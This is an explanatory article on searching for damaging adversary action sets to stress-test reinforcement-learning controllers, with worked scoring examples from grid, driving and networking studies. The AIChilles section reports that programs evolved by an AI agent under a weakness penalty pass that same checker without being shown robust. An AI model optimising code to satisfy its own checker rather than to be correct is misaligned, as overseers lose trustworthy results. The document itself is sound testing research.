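# Searching for adversarial action sets against reinforcement-learning controllers

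## What is being searched for, and what may the adversary do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. At each step, the program observes the state of a system, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. Training shifts the program towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. The result is a policy, a rule that maps each observation to an action. When a policy sets the controls of a physical system, such as a power grid, a wind farm or a vehicle, engineers call it a controller. These controllers can fail in conditions that their training never covered. One way to look for such failures is to list harmful actions for an imagined adversary and use a program to search for the combination that does the most damage.

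One example is a small electricity grid with solar panels on many roofs. Each panel feeds the grid through an inverter, which converts the panel's current into alternating current and can also raise or lower the local voltage. Capacitor banks that switch in and out, transformers with adjustable taps, and batteries also help steady the voltage. A controller reads the voltages and adjusts all of these devices. An adversary disables some of them, and the controller has to hold the voltage steady with the rest.

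Roberts, Ngo and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for DER Cyber-Attack Mitigation*, trained a controller for nearly this job ("DER" stands for distributed energy resources, such as rooftop solar panels). Their adversary has broken into some of the inverters and changed the settings that control how each one responds to voltage, which makes the grid's voltage oscillate. The controller can only change the same settings on the inverters the adversary has not compromised. In one run, the attack begins at second 200, the controller changes its inverters' settings just after second 250, and the oscillation stops almost at once. *Adam-based Augmented Random Search for Control Policies* (2022) describes a controller that must do the same task and also correct voltage imbalances.

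To avoid testing on a live grid, testers use a simulator, software that computes step by step how voltages respond to demand, sunshine, the controller's settings and the adversary's interference. A rollout is one simulated run of controller, system and attack together. In Roberts and colleagues' study, each rollout covers 700 one-second steps on a standard test model of a local network, and the controller makes a decision every 35 seconds. The scenario, written w, is everything in the run that the attack does not fix. It includes the demand and solar profiles, which Roberts and colleagues drew afresh for each training run. The share of inverter capacity that the adversary controls, which they varied between 15 and 50 per cent, is part of the attack.

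### The search problem

Suppose the grid has 40 devices that an adversary could disable. The menu of adversary actions, A, then has 40 entries, and an attack that disables five devices is an action set S of five entries. Each rollout yields a loss, L(controller, S, w), which rises as the run gets worse; it might be the total time that voltages spend outside their safe band. From one or more losses the tester computes the fitness F, the number that the search tries to make as large as possible. F can be the loss itself or a difference between the losses of two runs, and the choice affects which attacks count as strong. With a budget of k actions and n scenarios, the problem is:

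find the set S ⊆ A, with |S| ≤ k, that maximises [F(S, w₁) + F(S, w₂) + … + F(S, wₙ)] / n.

The policy stays the same in every rollout. Averaging over scenarios lowers the score of an action set that does harm only because a cloud happened to block the sun at a particular moment.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) states the problem more generally. An adversary perturbs the environment with a sequence of disturbances, the simulator turns these into a sequence of states, and the search minimises a cost function that is low when the run is unsafe. This cost function is roughly the loss with its sign reversed. The survey separates three aims: finding any violation of a safety requirement, finding the most likely violation, and estimating how probable a violation is. The search for a damaging action set is closest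 to the first, except that it continues past the first failure to find worse ones. It does not estimate probability, so a very high-scoring attack may be one that no real adversary or accident would ever bring about.

Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its inner workings are unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Most testers of learned controllers work with black boxes in this sense. They put in S and w and get back a loss. The controller may belong to another company, and even with full access, a large neural network is hard to analyze directly. The menu also makes the search harder because each device is either disabled or not, so the search has no gradient to follow from one set to the next. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an intermediate case, "data-box" testing,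 in which the tester can see the training data but not the internals.

Rollouts also take a lot of computation. One fitness value requires at least n of them, and each simulates hundreds of steps. Zolfagharian and colleagues note that high-fidelity simulators often need heavy computing resources, and they regard exhaustive testing of such controllers as impossible. *WMAttack* (2026), a method for attacking agents that rely on a learned model of their world, is designed for limited rollouts. It starts with attack configurations that worked on similar tasks, then uses the results of each round of trials to decide how to allocate the next. This limit on the tester's rollouts is separate from the budget k, which limits the attack.

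### Where the adversary can act

The most direct adversary actions are events in the environment, such as a line tripping, a battery dropping out, or an inverter starting to follow harmful settings. These events change the grid but leave the controller itself intact.

The adversary can also tamper with the controller's commands on their way to the equipment. For example, the controller might order a battery to discharge at 80 per cent of its maximum rate, but the battery receives a command for 60 per cent. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) models this as a perturbation added to each action. One adversary in the paper had a separate limit at every step and chose each perturbation without regard to later ones. Another had a single limit over a window of time and planned how to spread it, and it did significantly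 more harm with the same total perturbation allowed. Both are white-box attacks, meaning they use the controller's neural network to compute which direction of change does the most harm, whereas a black-box search has to find that direction from rollouts.

The adversary can also remove actions before the controller chooses. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studied this in small poker games and two board games. In one board game, a player crosses a five-by-five board towards a goal while a predator tries to intercept it. The player's average reward was 0.70 without interference and 0.04 when each move vanished at random with probability 0.3. A learned adversary, which chose the move to remove based on the position on the board, reduced the reward to −0.58. Always removing "up" left it at 0.71, because the player took another route, and in the second board game the same fixed removal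 helped the player. These results illustrate that removing an action matters only where the controller needs that action. The comparison is limited, however, because Kujur chose the fixed removal in advance and did not search for the worst one. The players also kept learning during the attack, whereas a controller under test usually does not.

On a grid, events and removals often occur together. In Grid2Op, an open-source framework for training and testing grid controllers, the adversary (the "opponent") can disconnect a power line, and the controller must then wait a set number of steps before it can reconnect that line. The attack both changes the flow of power and removes one of the controller's possible responses.

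The last kind of adversary action is a move by another agent in the same system. Corso and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a test vehicle never hit a pedestrian. Whether the vehicle meets it depends on what the pedestrian does as well as on the car. On the voltage grid, the other agent could be the operator of a large fleet of batteries who charges them all at the worst moment. The harm then comes from a legitimate participant's choices, without any equipment failing or any command being changed.

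All of these leave the controller's readings true. Much of the research on attacks against reinforcement learning instead falsifies what the controller observes. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, shifted a grid controller's voltage readings within a small fixed limit and counted how often the true voltages left their permitted range. The count rose from 650 to 5,437 violations. A cruder version caused only 3,000 violations but lowered the controller's reward further, so which attack was worse depends on the measure. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), an adversary sets the rear turbine's power reading to zero without touching the turbine itself.

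Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, find that most published attacks perturb the state and relatively few target actions or rewards. They count both false observations and real changes to the environment as state attacks. A tester has good reason to separate the two, because a failure on false readings may be fixed with better sensors or a check on the data, while a failure on true readings means that either the policy is at fault or the grid no longer has the means to recover. Zolfagharian and colleagues add that attacks which perturb states often produce situations that could not arise in the real environment.

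### Sets, schedules and policies

The adversary can use the same menu of actions for different kinds of attack. In the simplest, it triggers every action in S at once and leaves the effects in place. In a timed schedule, it triggers each action at a set time, such as disabling the battery at second 200 and the capacitor bank at second 410. The adversary fixes either plan before the run starts and does not change it in response to what happens during the run.

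A reactive adversary follows a policy that reads the current state and picks the next harmful action. *ACReL* (2021) shows such an adversary in a small game where an agent must reach a goal without touching lava. In some runs the adversary uses its whole budget early and fails, and the agent then continues undisturbed. In other runs it saves part of the budget until the agent has to pass close to the lava near the goal, then uses the rest to push the agent right beside the lava. A schedule could do this only if its designer knew in advance when the agent would arrive. Finding a good reactive policy is usually a reinforcement-learning problem itself.

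The number of candidates grows quickly from action sets to schedules to reactive policies. There are 658,008 ways to choose 5 actions out of 40 when order does not matter. If the controller decides at 20 moments in a run, as in the simulations of Roberts and colleagues (700 seconds at 35-second intervals), and the adversary can place each of its five actions at any of those moments, each set gives 20⁵ = 3.2 million schedules. If a reactive adversary can distinguish ten conditions of the grid and, in each, either picks one of the 40 actions or waits, it has 41¹⁰ possible policies, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁶.

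| Form of attack | Number of candidates |
|---|---|
| Exactly 5 actions out of 40 | 658,008 |
| Between 1 and 5 actions out of 40 | 760,098 |
| 5 actions out of 40, each at one of 20 moments | about 2.1 trillion |
| A rule for 10 grid conditions, 40 actions or waiting, no budget | about 13,000 trillion |

At one second per rollout, running one scenario for each of the 658,008 sets would take about seven and a half days, and running twenty for each would take about five months. Running one scenario for each timed schedule would take about 67,000 years. More generally, Corso and colleagues describe how the space of disturbance sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run.

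A method for finding strong sets has to test at least some combinations of devices together. Testing the 40 devices one at a time and combining the five worst works if the damage from each adds up, but on a grid it often does not. Two batteries may compensate for each other, so that losing either is harmless but losing both is severe. Testing single devices would rank both near the bottom. Conversely, the two most damaging devices may do their harm in the same way, so that disabling the second adds little.

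### Budgets and validity rules

Without a limit, the strongest attack is usually to take every available action, which is not a useful result. The simplest limit is a count, |S| ≤ k. Counts are easy to explain and compare, but they treat a rooftop inverter and a main transformer as equally hard to disable. A cost budget assigns each action a cost c(a) and requires the costs in S to total at most B, so an attack can consist of one high-cost action or many low-cost ones. The SPADES project, for example, arranges its grid adversary's actions in a hierarchy of costs. Lee and colleagues note that a budget on command tampering can represent the energy needed to influence equipment, or how far an adversary can go before being noticed. The costs are judgements about the real world, and if they are wrong, the search will return attacks whose costs were set too low.

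Budgets can also limit timing. An example configuration in Grid2Op sets an attack duration of 48 time steps, a cooldown of 288 steps and a budget of 0.5 per time step. If a step lasts five minutes, that is a four-hour outage and a one-day cooldown. According to Grid2Op's documentation page *Opponent Modeling*, the program checks that each attack is legal and within the opponent's budget. In the source code for Grid2Op's random opponent, the program replaces any attack that exceeds the remaining budget with an action that does nothing. This is sensible in a game, but a search program that doesn't detect the replacement will record the action set as harmless even though no rollout has tried it.

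Validity rules exclude attacks that could not happen. An adversary cannot disable a battery that is out of service, or give a transformer a tap position that it does not have. Zolfagharian and colleagues define a valid run as one in which every state is reachable from the starting state under the system's dynamics. Validity matters more in a search than in ordinary testing. A simulator may well compute an outcome for an impossible attack, and if that outcome is terrible, a program that maximises fitness will keep the attack and build others around it. The tester then has a list of failures that the controller does not need to prevent.

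Search effort is also wasted on attacks that are possible but that no controller could counter. If the adversary disables every device that can influence voltage, all controllers do equally badly, so the loss provides no information about the one being tested. Roberts and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that some inverters always remain outside the adversary's control.

Testers can enforce such rules by discarding invalid sets before the rollout, repairing them, or subtracting a penalty from their fitness. Corso and colleagues describe penalties for unlikely disturbances, and a driving study that penalised simulated road users for breaking traffic law. Discarding an invalid set avoids running its rollout. A penalty suits rules that can be broken to different degrees, but if it is too small, an impossible attack that does enough damage will still rank highest. Rules that are too strict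 can also exclude the very combination that the designers failed to imagine.

### A hand-written attack rule

Engineers attacked simulated grids before they used search to choose the attacks. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), at the French transmission operator RTE, proposed training grid controllers against a fixed opponent policy. Grid2Op includes opponents that cut lines at random and one that is more likely to cut heavily loaded lines.

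*Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peter and Korkali, 2024) uses a more aggressive rule on a test grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. At each attack interval, set to one time step, the opponent disconnects every line whose loading ρ (power flow as a fraction of the line's capacity) is at or above a threshold. If no line reaches the threshold, the opponent disconnects every line it may attack, which in this study means all 20. Peter and Korkali also raised the load on the grid by 25 per cent. Under these conditions the grid often failed in a single step.

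The rule reacts to the state of the grid, but it has no budget in the sense above. Taken literally, its second branch would cut every line whenever the grid was running comfortably, and no controller could keep the grid running after that. Yet Peter and Korkali report that the grid kept running under their controller. Something outside the written rule must have limited the opponent, perhaps Grid2Op's own restrictions on legal attacks. Until that is clear, the result is hard to treat as a measure of the controller's strength.

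They combined the opponent with N−k screening, a standard exercise in grid planning that checks what happens when any k of a grid's N lines are lost. With 20 lines there are 190 pairs and 15,504 sets of five, few enough to run them all, and they reported averages over all sets of each size. Results got worse as k grew without the controller but stayed nearly level with it. These averages describe the typical outage and would hardly change if one of the 15,504 sets caused a blackout every time, even though an adversary would choose that set.

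A search can find damaging sets of lines that aren't the most heavily loaded, because it scores each set by what happens in the rollout. Loading is a reasonable first guess at which lines matter, since the power from a lost line has to go somewhere and a heavily loaded grid has little room for it. But a rule based only on each line's present load misses pairs of lightly loaded lines that serve as each other's backup. It also ignores the controller, which may handle the loss of busy lines very well if it met those losses in training, but respond badly to the loss of a quiet one. A fair comparison gives the search and the rule the same budget. If the search may disconnect three lines, its best set should do more damage than disconnecting the three most heavily loaded.

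## How should an attack be scored?

A search needs one number per attack, and the tester usually gets it by comparing two rollouts. Write L_on(S, w) for the loss when the controller under test runs during attack S in scenario w, L_off(S, w) for the loss when that controller is off, and L_ref(S, w) for the loss when a reference controller, one known to be better or at least well understood, takes its place. The symbol ∅ stands for no attack. Three possible scores are:

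damage score = L_on(S, w) − L_on(∅, w)

defence gap = L_on(S, w) − L_off(S, w)

reference gap = L_on(S, w) − L_ref(S, w)

The damage score is high when an attack makes the run much worse than an ordinary day. The defence gap is high when the controller does more harm during the attack than leaving the devices alone would. The reference gap is high when another controller would have handled the attack much better.

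These can disagree completely. The invented figures below describe three attacks on the voltage grid in a scenario where the loss without an attack is 1.0.

| Attack | Loss, controller off | Loss, controller on | Loss, reference | Damage score | Defence gap | Reference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.8 | **7.0** | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | **2.5** |
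| C | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | **1.5** | 2.0 |

A search that maximises damage returns A, one that maximises the reference gap returns B, and one that maximises the defence gap returns C. Attack A would suggest to the engineers that the grid needs more equipment, B that the controller is too weak, and C that the controller is actively harmful. The sign of the score also matters, because reversing it makes the search favour the attacks that the controller handles best. The SPADES project's report gives contradictory descriptions of its score's direction.

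### Attacks that no controller could survive

Attack A has the highest damage score, but the reference controller only reduces the loss from 8.0 to 7.8. If the reference is close to the best possible, hardly any controller could counter A. A grid owner may still want to know about it, but a search for high damage scores will tend to return many similar attacks, because removing the controller's means of response reliably raises the loss.

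Subtracting the no-attack loss does not prevent this. In a fixed set of scenarios, L_on(∅, w) is the same for every attack, so the damage score ranks attacks in the same order as the raw loss. The subtraction helps only when the tester compares attacks run in different scenarios, where a high loss may come from difficult weather.

Unwinnable tasks caused the same trouble in research on environment design, where a program builds the tasks on which a learning agent trains. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) had such a program place the walls, start and goal of small mazes. When they rewarded the program for lowering the agent's score, an approach known as minimax training, it produced mazes whose goal no agent could reach. In another test, the program applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot.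 The researchers gradually raised the limit on those forces over the first 300 rounds of training. After they removed the limit, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

Their remedy, called PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist, which trains in the same mazes as the first agent, the protagonist. The maze-building program's reward is then the regret:

regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist),

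where U is the total reward an agent collects in the maze. In an unsolvable maze neither agent collects anything, so the regret is zero. In decision theory, regret is the difference between the payoff of a decision and the best payoff available in the same situation. The antagonist only approximates that best payoff, because it is still learning as well.

In a hand-designed labyrinth that none of the agents had seen, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for minimax agents and none for agents trained on random mazes. In a harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 per cent of trials and the others in none. These numbers measure how well the agents learned, whereas a controller under test has normally finished learning. The score's effect on the search still applies to testing. If fitness is damage alone, it keeps rising as the task becomes impossible,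 but if fitness is regret, it falls back to zero.

Regret also favours failures that are easy to fix. Dennis and colleagues point out that if agents get more reward for finishing sooner, the highest regret comes from the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. This bias is useful to a tester because a failure under a mild attack is harder to excuse.

### Comparing with the controller switched off

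The defence gap is a reference gap in which the reference does nothing. It takes little work to measure because nobody has to build a second controller. A positive value is also strong evidence that a better response was available. Under attack C, the operator could have reduced the loss from 3.5 to 2.0 by switching the controller off.

A negative defence gap is much less informative. Under attack B, the controller reduces the loss from 5.0 to 4.5, which gives a defence gap of −0.5, so a search for harmful controllers would discard the attack. But the reference reduces the same loss to 2.0, so the controller achieves only 0.5 of a possible reduction of 3.0. By the reference gap, this is the worst failure of the three. A controller that helps slightly under every attack never has a positive defence gap, however poor it is.

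"Off" also needs a definition. On the voltage grid, it could mean that every device stays at its last setting, or that the inverters return to factory settings and follow their own local rules. The timing of the switch matters too. If the controller is off from the start of the run, the grid may be in a different condition when the attack begins, so the gap mixes the controller's response to the attack with the effects of what it did beforehand. In some systems the comparison is close to useless. For example, a moving car with its controller off will probably crash even without an attack, so almost any controller looks helpful by comparison.

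### Finding a reference

The reference gap avoids the blind spot over attack B, but it is only as good as the reference. If L_best is the lowest loss that any controller could achieve under the attack, then

L_on − L_ref = (L_on − L_best) − (L_ref − L_best).

An attack's score is the controller's true shortfall minus the reference's shortfall. If the reference achieves only 4.4 under attack B, the score drops from 2.5 to 0.1 and the search passes over B, even though the controller performs just as badly as before.

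Computer networking has a good supply of references, because engineers wrote rules for steering traffic long before anyone trained a policy to do it. Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *GENET*, used those rules to choose training conditions for reinforcement-learning controllers that stream video, set sending rates or share requests among servers. For a configuration p, such as a range of bandwidths and delays, they define

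Gap(p) = R(rule, p) − R(controller, p),

where R is the average reward over ten simulated networks generated from p. (Reward is higher for better runs, so the subtraction runs the other way round from a loss.) Genet searches for the configuration with the largest gap, adds it to the training mix, trains further and searches again. Its controllers performed 8 to 25 per cent better than conventionally trained ones in video streaming, 14 to 24 per cent better in setting sending rates, and 15 per cent better in load balancing.

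Xia and colleagues found that a controller's gap to an old rule predicted the benefit of training more closely than its gap to the best possible result, computed with knowledge of the true bandwidth. In one example with two sets of network recordings, the set with small, rapid fluctuations had the larger gap to this optimum, but training on it barely improved performance on that set and worsened it on the other. Training on the other set improved performance on both.

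That result is about training, but it also raises a fairness problem for testing. A reference that has access to future conditions will beat the controller by a wide margin wherever those conditions are hard to predict, and the tester will record failures that no controller could have avoided with the information it had. A fair reference should read the same measurements, set the same devices and act at the same pace as the controller. One learned controller in the Genet study waits for a batch of perhaps 10 to 50 acknowledgements before it changes its sending rate, while the conventional rules can react to each one. When bandwidth drops suddenly, the rules will perform better, and retraining the policy may not close the gap. The slower reaction is a real defect, but it comes from the controller's design, and the policy may already be doing as well as that design allows.

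Weak references cause the opposite error. When Xia and colleagues deliberately used bad rules, such as sending each request to the busiest server, the search found no useful training conditions because the controller soon beat the rule everywhere. Ordinary rules also perform badly in some conditions. Cubic, a widely used rule for setting sending rates, slows down after any lost packet, even when the loss is random and the link has plenty of room, so a controller compared with Cubic will seldom look bad on links with random losses. Xia and colleagues suggest using several rules and taking the largest gap to any of them. On the grid, a tester could include "controller off" in this set, and the reference gap would then never be smaller than the defence gap.

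### Avoidable collisions

Engineers who test self-driving cars have faced a more practical form of this problem, because a search finds many collisions and someone must decide which ones the car should have avoided. In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) tested an industrial path planner, the component that chooses the car's route through nearby traffic. The planner gives each candidate path a weighted penalty score and picks the path with the lowest score. They call a collision avoidable if the same planner with different weights gets through the same scenario safely.

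They compared a sequential search, which looks for a collision and then for weights that prevent it, with a combined search, which varies the scenario and the weights together. The combined search found more avoidable collisions, including some when the sequential search found none, because a search for collisions alone can settle on crashes so severe that no weights prevent them. This is attack A again, in an industrial planner. *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner*, a poster from the same project (Calò, Liu and colleagues, 2020), gives the combined search's two objectives, which are to maximize the difference in danger between the original and alternative planners and to change the weights as little as possible.

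Here the search finds a new reference for each attack, so none has to be supplied, but this weakens the conclusion. The poster warns that weights which prevent one collision may not prevent others. The method therefore shows only that some setting would have avoided a particular crash, not that a better planner exists overall. Follow-up work by the group searched for weights that resolve several collisions at once. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) makes an even more generous comparison, reporting that an ideal driving system could have avoided more than 90 per cent of the generated accidents by acting about two seconds before impact. Because an ideal system is a demanding standard, that percentage is better evidence about the scenarios than about what any real car could do.

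Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, criticise the definition based on weights because a crash may come from faulty perception or from the planner's logic, which no choice of weights can repair, and because a test based on one planner's weights does not transfer to another car. They judge avoidability against a model of a careful human driver published by the Japanese car makers' association. When a car cuts in from the next lane, the model driver notices the danger once the other car has moved 0.375 metres sideways, then takes 0.4 seconds to judge it and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. If this driver would have stopped in time, the collision counts as avoidable.

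The model only brakes, so steering might have prevented some of the collisions classed as unavoidable. Its errors therefore mostly excuse the system under test, which makes the remaining failures stronger evidence against that system. Tran and colleagues built benchmarks in which oncoming cars make a U-turn or swerve out of their lane. Autoware, an open-source driving system, and six learned driving agents all showed safety weaknesses in scenarios where the careful driver would have avoided a collision.

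A cheaper option skips the reference run altogether. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, check the last two seconds before each collision. They count the crash as avoidable if at any sampled moment the car had at least five metres of free space to the side, or if the clear distance ahead exceeded its stopping distance,

d = v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres,

where v is the speed in metres per second and 6.5 is an assumed maximum braking rate. At 20 metres per second, d is about 32 metres. The check does not ask whether the car could have reached the free space in time, and the authors themselves call it weak evidence of a correctable fault. With the same driving software, it labelled 39.80 per cent of collisions avoidable in one experimental setup and 80.27 per cent in another with a different speed policy. A share that doubles when the speed policy changes is a poor basis for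 comparing controllers across studies.

### AIChilles: comparing a program with its predecessor

A team that replaces one program with another can use the old program as a reference. *AICHILLES* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for programs that an AI agent has rewritten many times, keeping the versions that score best on a fixed set of workloads. Its tool, AIChilles, searches for valid workloads on which the evolved program does worse than the original. This is relevant here because it shows that a search can be built on comparing outcomes. However, AIChilles tests programs, not reinforcement-learning controllers, so its findings don't directly show how often learned controllers fail. Yajie Zhou was also one of the two lead authors of the Genet study.

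Both programs run on each workload. In the conditions below, t is running time, m is peak memory and q is solution quality. Primed symbols refer to the evolved program, and the tester chooses the factors F.

| Weakness | Condition | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | P′ crashes or gives an invalid result, and P does not | 7 |
| Running time | t′ > F_t × t | 25 |
| Memory | m′ > F_m × m | 11 |
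| Solution quality | q′ < q | 6 |

The 49 weaknesses came from 30 evolved programs, which covered five applications, three frameworks for evolving code and two language models. Nearly three quarters of the weaknesses concern time or memory. One evolved program, for instance, decides how many copies of each part of an AI model to spread across a set of processors. The original program assigns copies one at a time, while the evolved version assigns them in batches of 20 from a shortlist of the busiest parts. With 8 parts and 288 copies, the shortlist has only 8 entries, so the program reads past the end of it and crashes. Batching also lowers solution quality on other inputs, because the load changes after every assignment and the shortlist is soon out of date.

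AIChilles first extracts the workload's parameters from the code that scores the programs. A language model then infers which combinations of parameters are valid, and the tool checks these by running sample workloads on P. This step guards against invalid attacks, a common problem in searches for failures. Four agents then search for one type of weakness each, because a single agent tended to produce variations of a crash once it had found one. The agents modify workloads and keep those with the largest divergence between P and P′. They also favour workloads that make P′ behave in new ways.

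Zhou and colleagues ran AIChilles and four other methods for six hours each and repeated the comparison five times. AIChilles found up to 12 distinct running-time weaknesses in a program that schedules database transactions, while no other method found more than three on any application. None of the other methods found any loss of solution quality. One of them, a mutational fuzzer (a program that makes random changes to its most promising inputs), also ranked workloads by the performance gap between the two programs. So the comparison with P cannot explain all of AIChilles's advantage, much of which must come from how it generates and selects workloads.

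The researchers also put AIChilles inside one of the evolving frameworks. It searched each new program for weaknesses for 100 rounds, and the program lost 100 points if it found any. AIChilles found no weaknesses in the final programs, whereas all four types still appeared somewhere when the language model was only warned about them. Much of the reported gain over the human-written programs also disappeared, falling from 19 per cent to nothing in one application and from 49 to 3.9 per cent in another, although the program that spreads copies across processors scored higher than before. Because the same tool both penalised weaknesses and ran the final check, the result shows that the programs pass AIChilles, not that they are robust.

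The count of 49 is also imprecise. The researchers treat failures as one weakness if the same function in P′ dominates the failing runs, which only approximates a shared cause. The condition for solution quality has no minimum size, so in principle a trivial drop qualifies. AIChilles also cannot detect a workload on which P and P′ do equally badly, for the same reason that Genet misses links where Cubic is weak. Still, the design would suit a team that retrains a grid controller every few months. The previous version can serve as the reference, and a large gap identifies an attack that the old controller handled and the new one does not.

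### Ratios

The factors F_t and F_m make two of the AIChilles conditions ratios. Ratios are useful because they have no units, but when the denominator is small, a negligible difference can produce a large ratio. For example, if P finishes in one millisecond and P′ in five, the ratio is five, but no user will notice the difference.

The danger grows when a search maximises the ratio. A natural candidate is the share of the available protection that the controller fails to deliver:

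(L_on − L_ref) / (L_off − L_ref).

This ratio is 0 if the controller matches the reference and 1 if it is no better than being off. For attacks A, B and C it is 0.17, 0.83 and 4.0. A fourth attack, D, has losses of 1.52 with the controller off, 1.60 with it on and 1.50 with the reference. These losses are nearly equal, yet the ratio is 0.10 / 0.02 = 5, so D ranks first. A search would find many attacks like D, because any attack that makes the off and reference losses nearly equal can get a high ratio.

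Adding a constant to the denominator limits the effect. With 0.5 added, D's score falls to 0.19 and C still ranks first with 2.0. But the constant is arbitrary, and it is usually simpler to search on the difference, then use the ratio to describe the attacks that pass a minimum level of damage.

### Pass or fail, or a matter of degree

A binary score records only whether the run failed, for example whether any voltage left its permitted band for more than a minute. It is easy to explain and count, but it is a poor guide for a search. If one attack in a thousand causes a failure, the other 999 all score zero, so the scores don't show which of them came close. All failures also get the same score, so the scores don't show which failure is worst.

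In their driving tests, Ghazal and colleagues record both whether the car crashed and a weighted sum of four measures. These are the shortest estimated time to a collision, the smallest distance to another vehicle, the shortfall against a safe distance, and the time that passed before any crash. The sum scores every run, including those without a collision. However, somebody has to choose the weights, and a search will exploit whichever measure is easiest to raise.

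Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, that scoring driving scenarios by how close they come to a collision concentrates the search on near-collisions and leaves other hazards unexplored. Their method first looks for conflicts, which are intermediate hazardous situations, and then modifies them until the cars collide. On Baidu's Apollo driving system, it found up to 12 distinct types of collision in a single run, twice as many as the best existing methods, with fewer simulations. A graded score therefore works best when its middle values mark real steps towards failure, and it isn't obvious that a slightly low voltage on a power grid is a step towards a blackout.

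The comparison of two controllers can also be binary. Tran and colleagues count a collision against the car only if the careful driver would have avoided it, and the correctness condition in AIChilles has the same form. A sensible approach is to search using a graded gap between the two controllers, then count the attacks under which the tested controller fails and the reference passes.

### The worst moment or the whole run

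A 700-second rollout produces 700 voltage readings for every point on the grid, and the loss has to reduce them to one number. One attack might push a voltage 0.30 units outside its band for seven seconds and leave it inside for the rest of the run, while another holds it 0.02 units outside throughout. The short attack has the worse maximum (0.30 against 0.02) but the milder average (0.003 against 0.02). The maximum is the better guide if brief extremes trip protective equipment, and the average is better if the harm comes from hours of strain on transformers. The measures that Ghazal and colleagues take from the closest approach are based on the worst moment, which suits collisions because a single instant decides the outcome.

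When an attack is scored by the gap between the controller's run and a reference run, subtracting the two maxima is generally safer than taking the largest difference at any single moment, which penalises delay. If an identical voltage dip occurs in both runs, but 35 seconds later in one, the difference is large at both dips even though neither controller did better. Subtracting the maxima avoids this, but it may compare different events, since the controller's worst moment may come at second 210 and the reference's at second 600.

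Average and total losses give misleading scores when a run ends early, as happens in simulators that stop as soon as the grid collapses. Suppose the score is the total loss and each attack starts at second 200. An attack that causes a blackout at second 220 accumulates only 20 seconds of loss, while one that causes mild trouble until the end of the run accumulates 500 seconds. The search then ranks the mild attack higher. The tester can correct this by adding the maximum loss for every second that the simulator did not run.

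### Using the same random seed

All three scores are differences between two runs, and chance affects both. A random seed is the starting number from which a simulator generates its random events, such as passing clouds. If the attacked run has a cloudy afternoon and the comparison run has a clear one, part of the gap is weather. Running both with the same seed removes most of this. The variance of the difference is

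Var(L_on − L_ref) = Var(L_on) + Var(L_ref) − 2 Cov(L_on, L_ref).

Suppose each loss has a standard deviation of 1.0 across seeds. With separate seeds, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference is 2. With shared seeds and a correlation of 0.9, that variance is 0.2. To measure the average difference with a standard error of 0.1, the tester needs 200 pairs of runs with separate seeds or 20 with shared ones.

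Two runs with the same seed can still have different random events. If the simulator draws clouds, household demand and equipment faults from one random sequence, a controller that triggers one extra draw shifts every later one. Giving each source its own sequence, or fixing the weather and demand profiles in advance, prevents this. In traffic simulations, other drivers react to the car, so two runs diverge even when every random draw matches, and pairing runs by seed helps less.

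Pairing does not remove the bias from picking the best of several runs. To estimate regret, Dennis and colleagues run both agents several times in the same maze and subtract the protagonist's average reward from the antagonist's best. They report that this reduces noise in training, but it would be risky for a tester. If two identical controllers each run five times, and their losses vary only by chance, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1.0, the best run of one will beat the mean of the other by about 1.2 on average. Taking the largest gap to any of several references has a similar effect unless the tester averages each reference's loss first.

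Comparison also doubles the number of rollouts. The damage score needs one no-attack run per scenario, which every attack can share, but both gaps need a second run for every attack. The tester can skip many of these second runs. If losses are never negative, the gap cannot exceed L_on, so once a search has found attack B with a gap of 2.5, any attack with L_on below 2.5 in the same scenario cannot beat it and needs no reference run. AIChilles saves work in a similar way by running P′ first and dropping workloads that repeat known behaviour before it runs P. For the few attacks left at the end, the tester can run the controller on, off and replaced by the reference, and publish all three losses so that readers can compute whichever score they trust.

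## How does local search choose a set of actions?

Local search starts with one action set, tries every small change to it and keeps the change that raises the fitness most. On the voltage grid, the set might be five of the 40 devices, and a small change might leave one battery running and disable a capacitor bank instead. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a starting set S within the budget and compute its fitness.
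2. List its neighbours, which are all the sets within budget that differ from S by adding one action, dropping one, or swapping one for an action outside S.
3. Compute the fitness of each neighbour in the same scenarios.
4. If the best neighbour scores higher than S, make it the new S and go back to step 2.
5. If no neighbour scores higher, record S and restart from a different set. When the rollouts run out, return the best set on record.

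This kind of local search is also called hill climbing, and a set that no single change improves is a local optimum. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers of reinforcement-learning agents already use hill climbing to adjust numerical settings, such as a vehicle's starting position. Here the search moves between action sets instead.

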